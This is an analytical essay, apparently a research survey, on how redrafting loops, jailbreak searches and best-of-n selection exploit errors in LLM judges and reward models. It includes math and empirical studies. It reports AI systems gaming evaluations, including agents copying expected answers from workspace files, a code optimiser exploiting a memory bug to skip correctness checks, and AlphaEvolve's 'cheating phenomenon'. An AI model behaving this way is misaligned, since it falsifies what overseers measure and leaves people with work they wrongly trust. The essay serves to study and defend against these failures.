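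To correct for false positives, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each attack's success rate by the share of the judge's passes that people confirmed. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The paper also advises collecting several passes per request instead of stopping at the first. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends the same kind of correction after checking judges against 596 human-labelled replies.

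The paper's evidence on adaptive search is less clear. Human-rated harmfulness stayed largely flat as attacks progressed, but the judges' scores did not rise consistently either, so the data do not show search raising a judge's score while the replies stay harmless. The study may have missed this effect because it labelled only replies that had already cleared StrongREJECT's pass mark. The paper also classes PAIR as an attack without judge feedback, but PAIR's updater receives the judge's score and its search stops on a pass, so the paper's comparison of attack types cannot isolate the effect of feedback.

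### What carries over to other loops

An automated jailbreak search optimises the judge's score, though the target is a different model. The judge scores the target's replies, and the search uses those scores to decide which requests to keep and when to stop. The search therefore succeeds against the target only to the extent that the judge scores those replies correctly.

A company that has one LLM redraft a report until another gives it a 9 is in the same position as someone running a jailbreak search. It chose the judge, wants it to be accurate, and is harmed by its false positives. The redrafting model has a more direct route to the judge's errors than the updater in a jailbreak search, because it writes every word the judge scores. In the loop that Gong and colleagues describe, the updater can change what the judge reads only by getting the target to write something different, and the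 target may refuse.

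## The argument that a system querying its judge is attacking it

When one LLM redrafts a report until another scores it 9, nobody intends an attack, whereas research on the security of LLM judges usually starts with a deliberate attacker. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and sorted them by whether the judge is the target of an attack, the instrument of one, a defence, or just a measuring tool. The redrafting loop looks like it belongs in the last category. The argument that it is an attack begins by matching its parts to those of a score-based attack on an image classifier.

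| Attack on a classifier | Loop with a judge | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Judge | An LLM judge may score the same text differently each time |
| Margin | Score shortfall | The shortfall also closes when the work improves |
| Perturbation | Edit | An edit may change what the text says |
| Perturbation limit | What the proposer can plausibly write | This is a matter of probability, with no fixed boundary |
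| Adversarial example | False positive | Only a check of true quality can confirm it |

If a judge gives output $x$ the score $J(x)$ and has pass mark $\tau$, the counterpart of the margin is the shortfall, $\tau - J(x)$. The output passes when the shortfall reaches zero. The company's loop reduced the shortfall from 3 to 0 in fourteen queries.

The comparison is weakest at this point, because the limit on changes leaves an image attack no honest way to succeed. A redrafting model can close the shortfall by writing a better report. If $Q(x)$ is the true quality on the same scale as the score, and $e(x) = J(x) - Q(x)$ is the judge's error, then every change in score has two parts:

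$$\Delta J = \Delta Q + \Delta e$$

Whether a loop's queries do harm depends on how its gains in score divide between $\Delta Q$ and $\Delta e$. In the image attack $\Delta Q$ is zero by construction, but in the redrafting loop it may be most of the gain. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, averages $e$ over everything a system produces, and warns that the average is meaningless unless score and quality share a scale.

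### No original to preserve

Adversarial examples can be made from scratch, so the comparison does not fail merely because the redrafting model has no original input that must stay recognisable. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* describes some attackers who may alter a given input however they like if its content survives, as when a pirate crops a boxing broadcast to get it past a copyright filter. Others start from nothing and may submit any input that does a certain job, such as malware that still has to run. The redrafting model has about as much freedom as the malware author, since it may write any text that is a report on this supplier's finances.

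*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest designed around this kind of freedom. Attackers could submit any picture that was plainly a bird or a bicycle, and they won if the model confidently gave the wrong answer. Without a starting picture, nobody knew the right label in advance, so the organisers planned to show each submission to a panel of people and count an attack only if the whole panel agreed on what the picture showed.

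It is also hard to tell when a judge has been fooled. An attacker who slightly alters a labelled photograph knows the attack worked if the classifier's answer no longer matches the label. The company can't tell from a score alone whether the judge was wrong, so somebody has to check the report. False positives are harder to recognise without an original to compare against, but they are still errors.

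The range of text the proposer can plausibly write replaces the perturbation limit. An LLM gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, but as Wahi points out, an output can be so unlikely that no practical number of samples would produce it. The range therefore depends on the query budget and on how well the feedback guides the search.

### Four premises

The argument that repeated queries drive score and quality apart needs four premises:

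1. The judge has false positives among the outputs the proposer can reach.
2. The proposer sees feedback and may resubmit.
3. The loop uses that feedback to raise the score.
4. Some gains in score come more cheaply from the judge's errors than from better work.

The conclusion is that the score rises more than true quality as queries accumulate. Quality may fall, stay flat, or rise more slowly than the score.

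A loop *has the structure of an attack* if it receives feedback, may resubmit, and uses the feedback to raise its score. Anyone can establish this by reading the software, without knowing how good the judge is. A loop *succeeds as an attack* if it ends with a bad output that the judge passes, which also requires the judge to have errors that the loop can reach with less effort than honest work takes. People who dispute whether a redrafting loop "is" an attack are often disputing different claims. Nearly every such loop has the structure of an attack, so having it is little evidence of harm. Success would matter much more to the company, and it has to be shown for each judge and proposer.

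*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* similarly divides the risk into a system's ability to exploit the model that checks it and its incentive to do so. The essay rates training on a learned reward model as medium in ability and high in incentive, with a high overall risk. It rates imitation learning, in which a model copies demonstrations, as medium in ability but low in incentive, with a low to medium overall risk. These ratings are subjective, but they show why access to the checker is by itself a poor guide to the risk, because a model that copies demonstrations gains nothing from the checker's mistakes.

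### Errors within reach

Judges make mistakes, but it is unclear whether a fluent LLM would trigger them, because some of the best-known ways of fooling a model involve text that no competent writer would produce.

Such text can get high scores. A reward model is a judge trained on human preferences to return a single number, usually as the reward for training another model. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked one that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. They trained an LLM to raise the reward model's score, using only that score as feedback. A fixed remapping of the LLM's vocabulary turned its sentences into nonsense before they reached the reward model. On 100 test questions, GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48, while the trained gibberish averaged 33.64 with one remapping and 43.78 with another. With the second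 remapping, all 800 samples scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question.

Random gibberish averaged −3.42 and never beat GPT-5. The remapped text also scored poorly at first, averaging −18.15 before training in the run that later reached 43.78. A developer who tested the reward model on random nonsense would have concluded that it handled nonsense well, but the search used the scores to find errors that this test would have missed. A second reward model, built on a different LLM, failed in much the same way, with at least 92% of samples beating GPT-5.

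This experiment shows that such false positives exist and that scores alone can lead a search to them, but it gives no reason to expect a model redrafting a report to produce them. Zhang and colleagues had to remap the vocabulary to move away from natural language, and they retrained the LLM on its scores, which a redrafting loop doesn't do. They also switched off the penalty that normally keeps a model near its starting behaviour during training.

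The better answer to the doubt is that judges also overrate fluent, ordinary work. Wahi's field report describes a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. One package reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while the human expert gave it 1. Another package contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 too and praised its error handling as "defensive". Both packages were the sort of code people write, not the product of a search against the judge, and a coding model could easily write similar code.

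*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found errors of this kind in self-play, where a model trains on its own outputs, using judges that had no reference answer to compare against. These were errors of meaning, unlike the surface tricks in earlier attacks, and they also fooled judges from other model families. Prompting the judge to recompute the answer did not get rid of them. A wrong answer that reads well may get past both the judge and a human reader, who would at least notice an incoherent page.

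If the danger lay only in strange text, keeping the proposer close to its ordinary writing would be a good defence. It does help, up to a point. Wahi's framework paper measures the distance between a system's old and new behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $d$, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. If the judge's error varies over a range of width $M$, then the average error can't change by more than

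$$M\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}}$$

This is a ceiling, and a system can change a great deal without coming near it. Suppose there are three possible outputs, all worthless and equally likely, and the judge gives the middle one a score of 1 and the others 0. The average error starts at one third. If the system shifts to producing the first output 70% of the time and the other two equally often, it has changed a great deal, but its average error falls to 0.15. If it instead raises the middle output's share from 33% to 40%, it has hardly changed, but its average error rises to 0.40. In this example, the error depends more on which outputs the system shifts toward than on how far it shifts.

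### Raising the score without meaning to deceive

An adversarial example is usually defined as an input intended to cause a mistake. But the company asked the redrafting model for a good report, and the model may be trying to write one. On this view, calling the loop an attack wrongly implies that the model is trying to fool the judge.

Calling the queries an attack doesn't require the system to intend one, because the rule for keeping a change depends only on the score, as in random search on images. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* adopts a definition that includes intent, but it also describes adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. It notes that hand-written programs and human judges can be fooled too.

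Wahi's field report describes a case in which intent is very unlikely. An LLM was rewriting another model's instructions for rating code, and the loop kept whichever instructions brought the ratings closest to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, probably as an abbreviation. Without the guide, the rating model returned prose with no ratings. The surrounding software couldn't parse the prose and filled in a 3 for every quality. A flat 3 was closer to the typical reference score than the original model's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop therefore adopted the new instructions, and the problem went unnoticed until a human audit.

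Intent still affects how easily the loop finds the judge's errors, which is the fourth premise, but it doesn't change the structure. A proposer trying to fool the judge will test likely weaknesses first and skip the slow work of checking figures, while one trying to produce a sound report will mostly suggest edits that make it sounder.

*Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* stresses this difference, arguing that a system built to maximise a grader's output has to cope with adversarial inputs to that grader, whereas a system that holds the underlying value avoids the problem. A commenter objected that nobody can do without the benefits of planning. The reply was that planning is fine, and that the trouble comes from certain design choices, such as making the grader's output the goal. This only partly resolves the problem in the company's loop. A redrafting model that cared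 about the accounts might well refuse to add a footnote that supports nothing. But the software around it files the draft with the highest score, so it will favour a draft that gains such a footnote by accident, even if only one in thirty does.

### When error is the cheaper way to score

The strongest objection is that the judge may be mostly right. Most changes that raise the score should then also raise quality, and a system that raises its score would simply be getting better at its job.

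This confidence is justified for some judges. A judge that overrates everything by exactly one point is wrong about every report but still ranks them perfectly, so its error does no harm to a loop that seeks higher scores. Wahi's framework paper makes the general point that what matters is how the error relates to the outputs the search favours. The overall size of the error is little guide to that relationship.

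The paper also uses a small invented example to show how far a mostly accurate judge can mislead a loop. A system has five possible outputs, and three of them make up 96% of its ordinary output. The judge scores those three almost correctly and in the right order. It overrates the two rare ones, and it gives the rarest, whose true quality is 0.10, a perfect 1.00. Over ordinary outputs, the average score is 0.300 and the average quality is 0.309, so a routine check would find almost no bias.

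The system then gradually shifts its output towards whatever the judge scores highly. Quality improves from 0.31 to a peak of 0.67, when the average score is about 0.79. As the shift continues, the score rises to 0.92 but quality drops to 0.40. The objection therefore holds only until quality peaks, and the scores don't show when that happens. With a second judge, which overrates the most common output instead, quality gets worse from the start.

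One reason a loop may shift from improving the report to exploiting the judge's errors is that it runs out of faults it can fix. Suppose one rewrite in four fixes a real fault, as long as fixable faults remain, and one in twenty adds something the judge overrates. Either change raises the score by half a point, and the loop discards every rewrite that doesn't raise it. A report that starts with an accurate score of 6 needs six such gains to reach 9.

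If the report has plenty of fixable faults, the loop reaches a score of 9 in about 20 rewrites. On average, five of the six gains are real, and the true quality is 8.5. If the model can fix only two faults, the other four gains have to come from the judge's errors. The loop then takes about 80 rewrites, and the true quality is 7. The same judge gives both reports a 9, but the count of 80 rewrites would be a useful warning if someone recorded it.

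So the fourth premise can be false at the start of a run and become true later. Once the proposer has made all the real improvements it can, $\Delta Q$ is zero or less, and any further rise in the score is error. This holds whatever the judge's average accuracy. The company can protect itself by stopping early, or by using a judge whose errors are so rare or so hard to reach that the score levels off.

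Sometimes exploiting the judge's errors is easier from the start than improving at the task. In Wahi's compliance suites, a judge compared the reasons a reviewing model gave for its findings with the reasons a human reviewer had written. A prompt optimiser found terms the judge favoured and instructed the model to open every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision at finding defects didn't change. A prompt optimiser can add vocabulary far more easily than it can get a model to explain a legal defect properly. Each pass rate comes from a single run, but the 57-point rise is far larger than the one-case difference Wahi usually saw when he reran an unchanged suite.

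The argument does not establish how often, in loops generally, exploiting the judge's errors is easier than improving the output. How hard each is depends on the task, the judge and the proposer, so experiments on selection and on rewriting are needed to measure the rates.

### Hard cases

A program that checks mathematical proofs line by line is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. A system could submit ten million attempts to a sound checker and learn from every rejection, exactly as an attacker would, and any attempt the checker accepted would still be a valid proof. Mathematicians take advantage of this with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites a program to raise a score that the user defines. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives the example of a program that proposes centres while a checker computes the resulting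 radius. As long as the checker is correct, it doesn't matter whether the program found the centres through fixed patterns, random tinkering or some other method.

The exemption depends on the checker testing the right statement, because even a faultless checker can certify something other than what the mathematician meant. The AlphaEvolve paper *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system sometimes exploited the difference between a condition that had to hold everywhere, such as positivity, and the discrete approximation the checker used in its place. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports that users of the same tool had to watch for perfect scores that came from a weak test suite. Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve documentation page *Reward hacking prevention* warns that the system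 may find inputs that earn artificially high scores, and advises users to validate the winners on held-out data.

If the checker is sound and the statement it checks is the right one, the first premise is false and the argument fails. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that acceptance by a reliable checker is strong evidence, but that the method works only in fields that have such checkers. They exist for proofs and many algorithms, but not for a report on a supplier's finances.

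A programming course lets students submit code as often as they like to an autograder, which runs hidden tests and returns a mark. A student who fixes a bug after each failed test is doing what the course intends. Another student might instead add special cases for the failing inputs until the mark is perfect. Both students' repeated submissions have the structure of an attack, and either student may finish with 100%.

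The verdict depends on what the mark is meant to measure. If it measures the program, a fuller set of tests will distinguish the two. If it measures what the student has learned, even a flawless program can be a false positive. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the example of a student who copies the right homework answers from a classmate. The grader is right to mark the answers correct but wrong to conclude that the student has learned the material. We therefore have to decide what a loop's judge is meant to measure before we can say whether the loop has gone wrong.

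Suppose the judge ignores the report and returns a random number between 0 and 100. A proposer that submits fourteen drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one can expect a score of about 93 with no change in quality, because it is picking the highest of fourteen random numbers. The scores are unrelated to quality, but the proposer also can't use them to steer later drafts, because past scores don't help predict the next one.

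Submitting the winner again exposes a judge that draws a new number each time, because the winner will then score 50 on average. But if the judge always gives the same text the same arbitrary number, the winner will get 93 again, and only a different judge will reveal that the number is meaningless. Real judges' scores can become partly arbitrary in this way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that jailbreak searches may be optimizing for noise specific to the judge, which would help explain why human ratings of harm stayed flat as the attacks continued.

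If the proposer submits once and the verdict is final, the second premise fails and the loop doesn't have even the structure of an attack. The judge may still pass a bad report at its usual rate for reports of that kind, but nobody has searched for a way to raise that rate. This holds only if the proposer has no other verdicts from the judge to learn from. If fifty teams each submit once and compare notes before the next round, they have a combined budget of fifty queries. A proposer whose developers trained it against the same judge has also had retries, during training.

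In early runs of Wahi's contract tests, the agents had access to files, and their workspace contained the results of past evaluations. They opened those files, found the expected answer to the current case and copied it. The agents scored 47 out of 47, while the same agent instructions scored 68.1% in a sealed environment without the files. Across six test suites, the runs with access all reported 100%, against 35.3% to 88.9% for clean runs. The copying was evident from a badly written case that the agents passed. Its expected answer was a complaint about a full stop in a standard preamble, which no honest reading of the contract could have produced.

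This is cheating, but it isn't a query attack. In the notation of Al Masoud and colleagues, a judge is a function of the samples it receives, $X$, and a context, $C$, which holds its instructions, criteria and examples. A query attack varies $X$ and observes the judge's output. The agents instead took part of $C$, which the judge was using to mark them, and could have scored full marks on a first submission with no feedback. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* anticipates this situation, arguing that if an attacker has an easier way to get what it wants than causing a labelling error, the theory of adversarial examples may be missing something important about that system.

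Tampering with the files and software around the judge also falls outside the argument. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's admission that its code-optimising system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation software, which in a number of cases let it skip the correctness check. The system may well have found the exploit by trial and error, guided by the score. But the flaw was in the software's security, so a more accurate judge would have made no difference. Cutting the query budget from a thousand to ten would not have stopped an agent that needed only one query. The remedy for stolen keys and skipped checks is to lock the files and isolate the software.

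## Choosing the best of many attempts

The weakest form of the attack is selection, in which the software around the proposer collects many attempts and keeps the one the judge rates highest. With enough attempts, this can produce a false positive even if the proposer never sees the judge's files or its answers. For example, suppose the company asks its model for fourteen drafts of the supplier report, each written from scratch, and submits the one with the highest rating.

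### When the judge passes or fails

An attempt at a task can end in three ways. With probability $p$ it is correct and the judge passes it. With probability $q$ it is wrong and the judge passes it. Otherwise the judge rejects it, which has probability $1-p-q$. If the attempts are independent, the judge rejects all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p-q)^n$, so the chance of at least one pass is

$$1 - (1-p-q)^n$$

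This approaches certainty as $n$ grows. The share of passed outputs that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

and $n$ does not appear in it. A pass on the ninetieth attempt has the same odds of being correct as a pass on the first. It also makes no difference whether the software keeps the first pass or picks one at random from all of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same result in different notation: the chance of ending up with a correct output is the product of the two expressions above, so it can never exceed $p/(p+q)$.

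On a task the model does well, with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.02$, one attempt passes 52% of the time, at least one of five attempts passes about 97% of the time, and 96% of the accepted outputs are correct. On a task the model can barely do, with $p = 0.001$ and the same $q$, at least one of 100 attempts passes 88% of the time, but only about 5% of the accepted outputs are correct.

The judge is no more lenient on the hard task than on the easy one. If it passes every correct output, it also passes 4% of the wrong ones on the easy task and 2% on the hard one. Results are poor on the hard task because the model produces almost no correct outputs. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the general rule that when a judge passes a fixed share of wrong answers, a pass is more likely to be false if the model is weaker.

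Most workloads contain both easy and hard tasks. The results below are for 1,000 tasks, half of each kind, with the same $p$ and $q$.

| Attempts per task | Tasks with an accepted output | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 271 | 251 | 20 | 93% |
| 10 | 595 | 485 | 110 | 81% |
| 100 | 940 | 502 | 438 | 53% |

The share of passes that are correct has not changed on either kind of task. The easy tasks pass in the first few attempts, and nearly all the later passes come from hard tasks, where a pass is weak evidence that the output is correct. Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds 17 correct outputs and 328 wrong ones. Someone who looks only at the judge's verdicts would see the completion rate rise from 27% to 94%.

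If a wrong output does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, three attempts per task is best for this workload. With 100 attempts, the company would be much better off not running the system.

### Unit tests checked against fuller tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect in code. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python tasks with a few unit tests each, and other researchers later extended both with many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the judge and the extended tests as the measure of true quality. They sampled at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest.

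In one false positive, a function meant to return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For some models, the passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's programs were on a single unchecked attempt, so these models could not match GPT-4o with any number of retries. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks.

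Stroebl and colleagues then gave one point for a correct program, subtracted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a false positive, and gave zero for a task with no passing program. They shuffled the 200 attempts for each task 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for each number of attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though they did not count computing time against the reward. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. When the penalty was low, the best number was much higher for some models because their false positives built up slowly. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

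They also modeled two kinds of task, with settings for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, that are similar to the invented workload above. In this model, Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones, and a quarter of the wrong programs pass the tests. On easy tasks, $p$ is 0.87 and $q$ is about 0.03, so 96% of the programs that pass are correct. On hard tasks, $p$ is 0.13 and $q$ is about 0.22, so only 37% of the programs that pass are correct.

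The models are old, the tasks are short, and people wrote the tests, so the exact optima are unlikely to carry over to current coding agents. But the ceiling applies to any model, task or tests, as long as attempts are independent and $q$ is above zero.

In a paper from October 2026, Iyengar tests the same formula on more varied material, including competition mathematics, science questions and repairs to real software. Iyengar also measured how often wrong programs pass the HumanEval tests, and the rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models produce more false positives, because that finding is about the share of passing programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that pass. A strong model's mistakes can be harder for the tests to catch and still make up a smaller share of its passes, because it makes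 fewer of them. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. Then $q$ is 0.031 and 97% of its passes are correct. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, $q$ is 0.0135 and only 88% of its passes are correct.

Mathematics problems are also a mixture of easy and hard. Llama-3-8B, an earlier Meta model, solves the average problem in one set 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and these are the ones on which it keeps submitting answers.

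Adding judges lowers $q$ only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar tested eight LLM judges on a set of 500 mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the pass rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change cut the pass rate for wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 attempts, raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

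A stricter judge also rejects more good work, which lowers $p$. When a coding agent had only one attempt at each software repair, discarding the repairs that an LLM judge doubted reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. Strictness helps when other attempts are available to replace the rejected ones.

### When the judge gives scores

When the judge returns only pass or fail, extra attempts add wrong outputs but never reduce the expected number of correct ones. With best-of-n sampling on scores, extra attempts can reduce it, because a wrong output with a higher score can replace a correct one that the proposer has already found.

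A standard way to express how hard best-of-n pushes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its outputs and the proposer's ordinary ones. Rank everything the proposer might write by the judge's score, and let $u$ be an output's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single attempt is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of $n$ attempts lands near $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, which piles up towards the top. If no two outputs tie, the divergence is

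$$D = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 1.4 for 10 attempts, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. It grows slowly and depends only on $n$, so it is the same however good the judge is.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what this pressure does to true quality. Human ratings of so many outputs would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They called it the gold model, used it to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. These smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were the judges. As $n$ grew, the gold score of the chosen answers first rose and then fell. It followed the curve

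$$R = \alpha\sqrt{D} - \beta D$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge. The first term dominates at small $D$ and the second at large $D$, with a peak where $\sqrt{D} = \alpha/2\beta$. By four times the divergence at the peak, the whole gain has gone.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 attempts, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger judges and more training data gave higher peaks, though judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger proposer gained less from selection but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. The main weakness is that the gold model is itself a judge, and people might disagree with it most about the unusual answers that a large search finds.

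*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula also includes the amount of preference data used to train the judge, and it accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

### Why true quality rises and then falls

Random error in the scores explains part of this. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An output that scores two points above the mean is then, on average, only one point better than the mean, and the other point is luck. This is the *winner's curse*, named after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. But true quality would still rise with the score, half as fast. Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this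 kind can't make true quality fall as scores rise, so something else must be happening at the top of the scale.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) offers an explanation of how the number of attempts affects best-of-n on tasks with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the best-scoring correct answer scores higher than the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With a few attempts, the top-scoring answer is usually correct because of the higher average. With many attempts, it is usually wrong, because the wider spread produces higher extreme scores.

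If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves with averages $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose the averages differ by 1 and $\sigma_c$ is 1. The turning point comes at about 23 attempts if $\sigma_w$ is 1.4, about 260 if it is 1.3, and about 270,000 if it is 1.2. A small change in how the judge scores wrong answers can therefore determine whether the system fails within a few dozen attempts or only after more attempts than anyone could practically make.

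Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and coding problems. Correct answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, so a wrong answer can get the top score when there are many attempts. With these recent judges, accuracy fell with more attempts in some settings but levelled off or kept rising in others. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that accuracy rises and then falls on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

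### Hedging against the judge

If quality peaks at some number of attempts, the simplest remedy is to stop there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the peak. The paper first proves that expected true quality changes direction at most once as the number of attempts, $n$, grows, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

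The theorem covers any bounded measure of true quality, which appears to be too broad. Suppose an output is worth 1 if its score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and is otherwise worth nothing. Such a judge overrates a band of slick but worthless outputs, but still gives its highest scores to good ones. Expected quality then changes direction twice, rising to 0.61 at three attempts, falling to about 0.05 at 45, and rising again to 0.63 at 1,000. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is probably the common case.

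Their method, HedgeTune, needs a set of outputs with both the judge's score and the true quality. It converts the scores to percentiles and looks for the $n$ at which one more attempt stops helping:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

Here $r(u)$ is the true quality of outputs at percentile $u$. The bracket is negative below a certain percentile and positive above it, because raising $n$ makes outputs below that percentile less likely to be chosen and outputs above it more likely. At $n = 50$, that percentile is the 98th. The search should stop when the outputs above it are no longer better, on balance, than those below it.

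The same calculation can tune *soft best-of-n*, which picks one of the $n$ outputs at random, with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$ for an output with score $s$. When $\lambda$ is zero, the scores have no influence, and when it is very large, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. Hedging here means choosing a $\lambda$ that favours high scores without always picking the highest-scoring output.

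Khalaf and colleagues first tested tuned soft selection on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a judge they had deliberately made inaccurate on the answers it scored highest. Even when the judge was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 attempts onwards. They then trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels flipped, and used them to choose among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where true quality under best-of-n rose and then fell with more attempts, the tuned rules kept it at its peak. Where the judge's scores conflicted with true quality from the start, the best setting was to ignore them.

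The drawback is that someone has to supply the true quality. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with a stronger judge. This is practical, but it passes on any errors that both judges share. The calibration may also go out of date. Iyengar found that the error rates of fixed tests change with the model under test, so a company that upgrades its proposer should calibrate again.

Yano and colleagues use no labels. They fit two bell curves to the scores as they come in and treat the higher one as the correct answers. After at least 32 attempts, they stop once they have passed the estimated point where more attempts start to lower accuracy. With the reward model most prone to this decline, the method beat ordinary best-of-n on the tasks where accuracy fell, and used less compute. It gained no accuracy on tasks where more attempts kept helping. The method assumes that correct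 answers score higher on average, so it doesn't protect against a judge that scores wrong answers higher.

### Ranking what a filter lets through

Many systems use two judges in sequence. A safety model discards the outputs it classifies as harmful, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how the second judge can magnify the errors of the first.

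In their toy example, 39% of outputs are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass by mistake, and the filter correctly rejects the remaining 60%. Choosing at random among the outputs that pass gives an unsafe one about 2.5% of the time, however many attempts there are, as in the earlier $p/(p+q)$ result. But if the reward model's errors are much larger on unsafe outputs, so that a few of them get very high scores, best-of-n chooses an unsafe output 2.3% of the time with one attempt and 99.96% with 8,192, even though the filter's accuracy stays the same.

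With real models, the effect was much smaller. Wachi and colleagues collected 256 replies to each of 714 harmful requests, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and ranked the rest with a reward model called Beaver. The share of chosen replies that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one attempt to 13.4% with 256. When they replaced only Beaver, using the newer Skywork reward model, the share fell to 6.8%.

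Swapping the reward model isolates its effect because the replies, the filter's decisions and the safety labels stayed the same. At 256 attempts, 1.6% of the choices were unsafe under both reward models because no safe reply had passed the filter. The difference between the models came from contests in which both safe and unsafe replies had passed, where an unsafe reply won 11.7% of the time under Beaver and 5.3% under Skywork. More attempts can therefore make a system safer or less safe, depending on how the reward model ranks the unsafe replies that the filter lets through. The safety labels came from another classifier, so the percentages are less certain than the contrast between the two reward models.

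Wachi and colleagues also tested a hedged rule that limits how far the choice can concentrate on a few high-scoring replies. The rule guarantees a limit on the damage that doesn't grow with the number of attempts. But with Skywork as the judge, 8.7% of its choices were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-n. When a judge ranks replies well, hedging loses some of the benefit of its ranking.

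### How far selection is an attack

Like a score-based attack, selection makes repeated attempts and keeps those the judge scores highest. But the proposer gets no feedback from the judge, so it writes its hundredth draft exactly as it would have written the first.

Selection can make a particular kind of output at most $n$ times as likely as it is in a single attempt, because that kind of output can win only if at least one of the $n$ attempts produces it. If one in a million of a proposer's drafts exploits some flaw in the judge, the best of 100 drafts will exploit it at most once in 10,000 runs. Guessing every push at once in the 100-coordinate image example was also selection, which is why it took so many more tries than following the scores.

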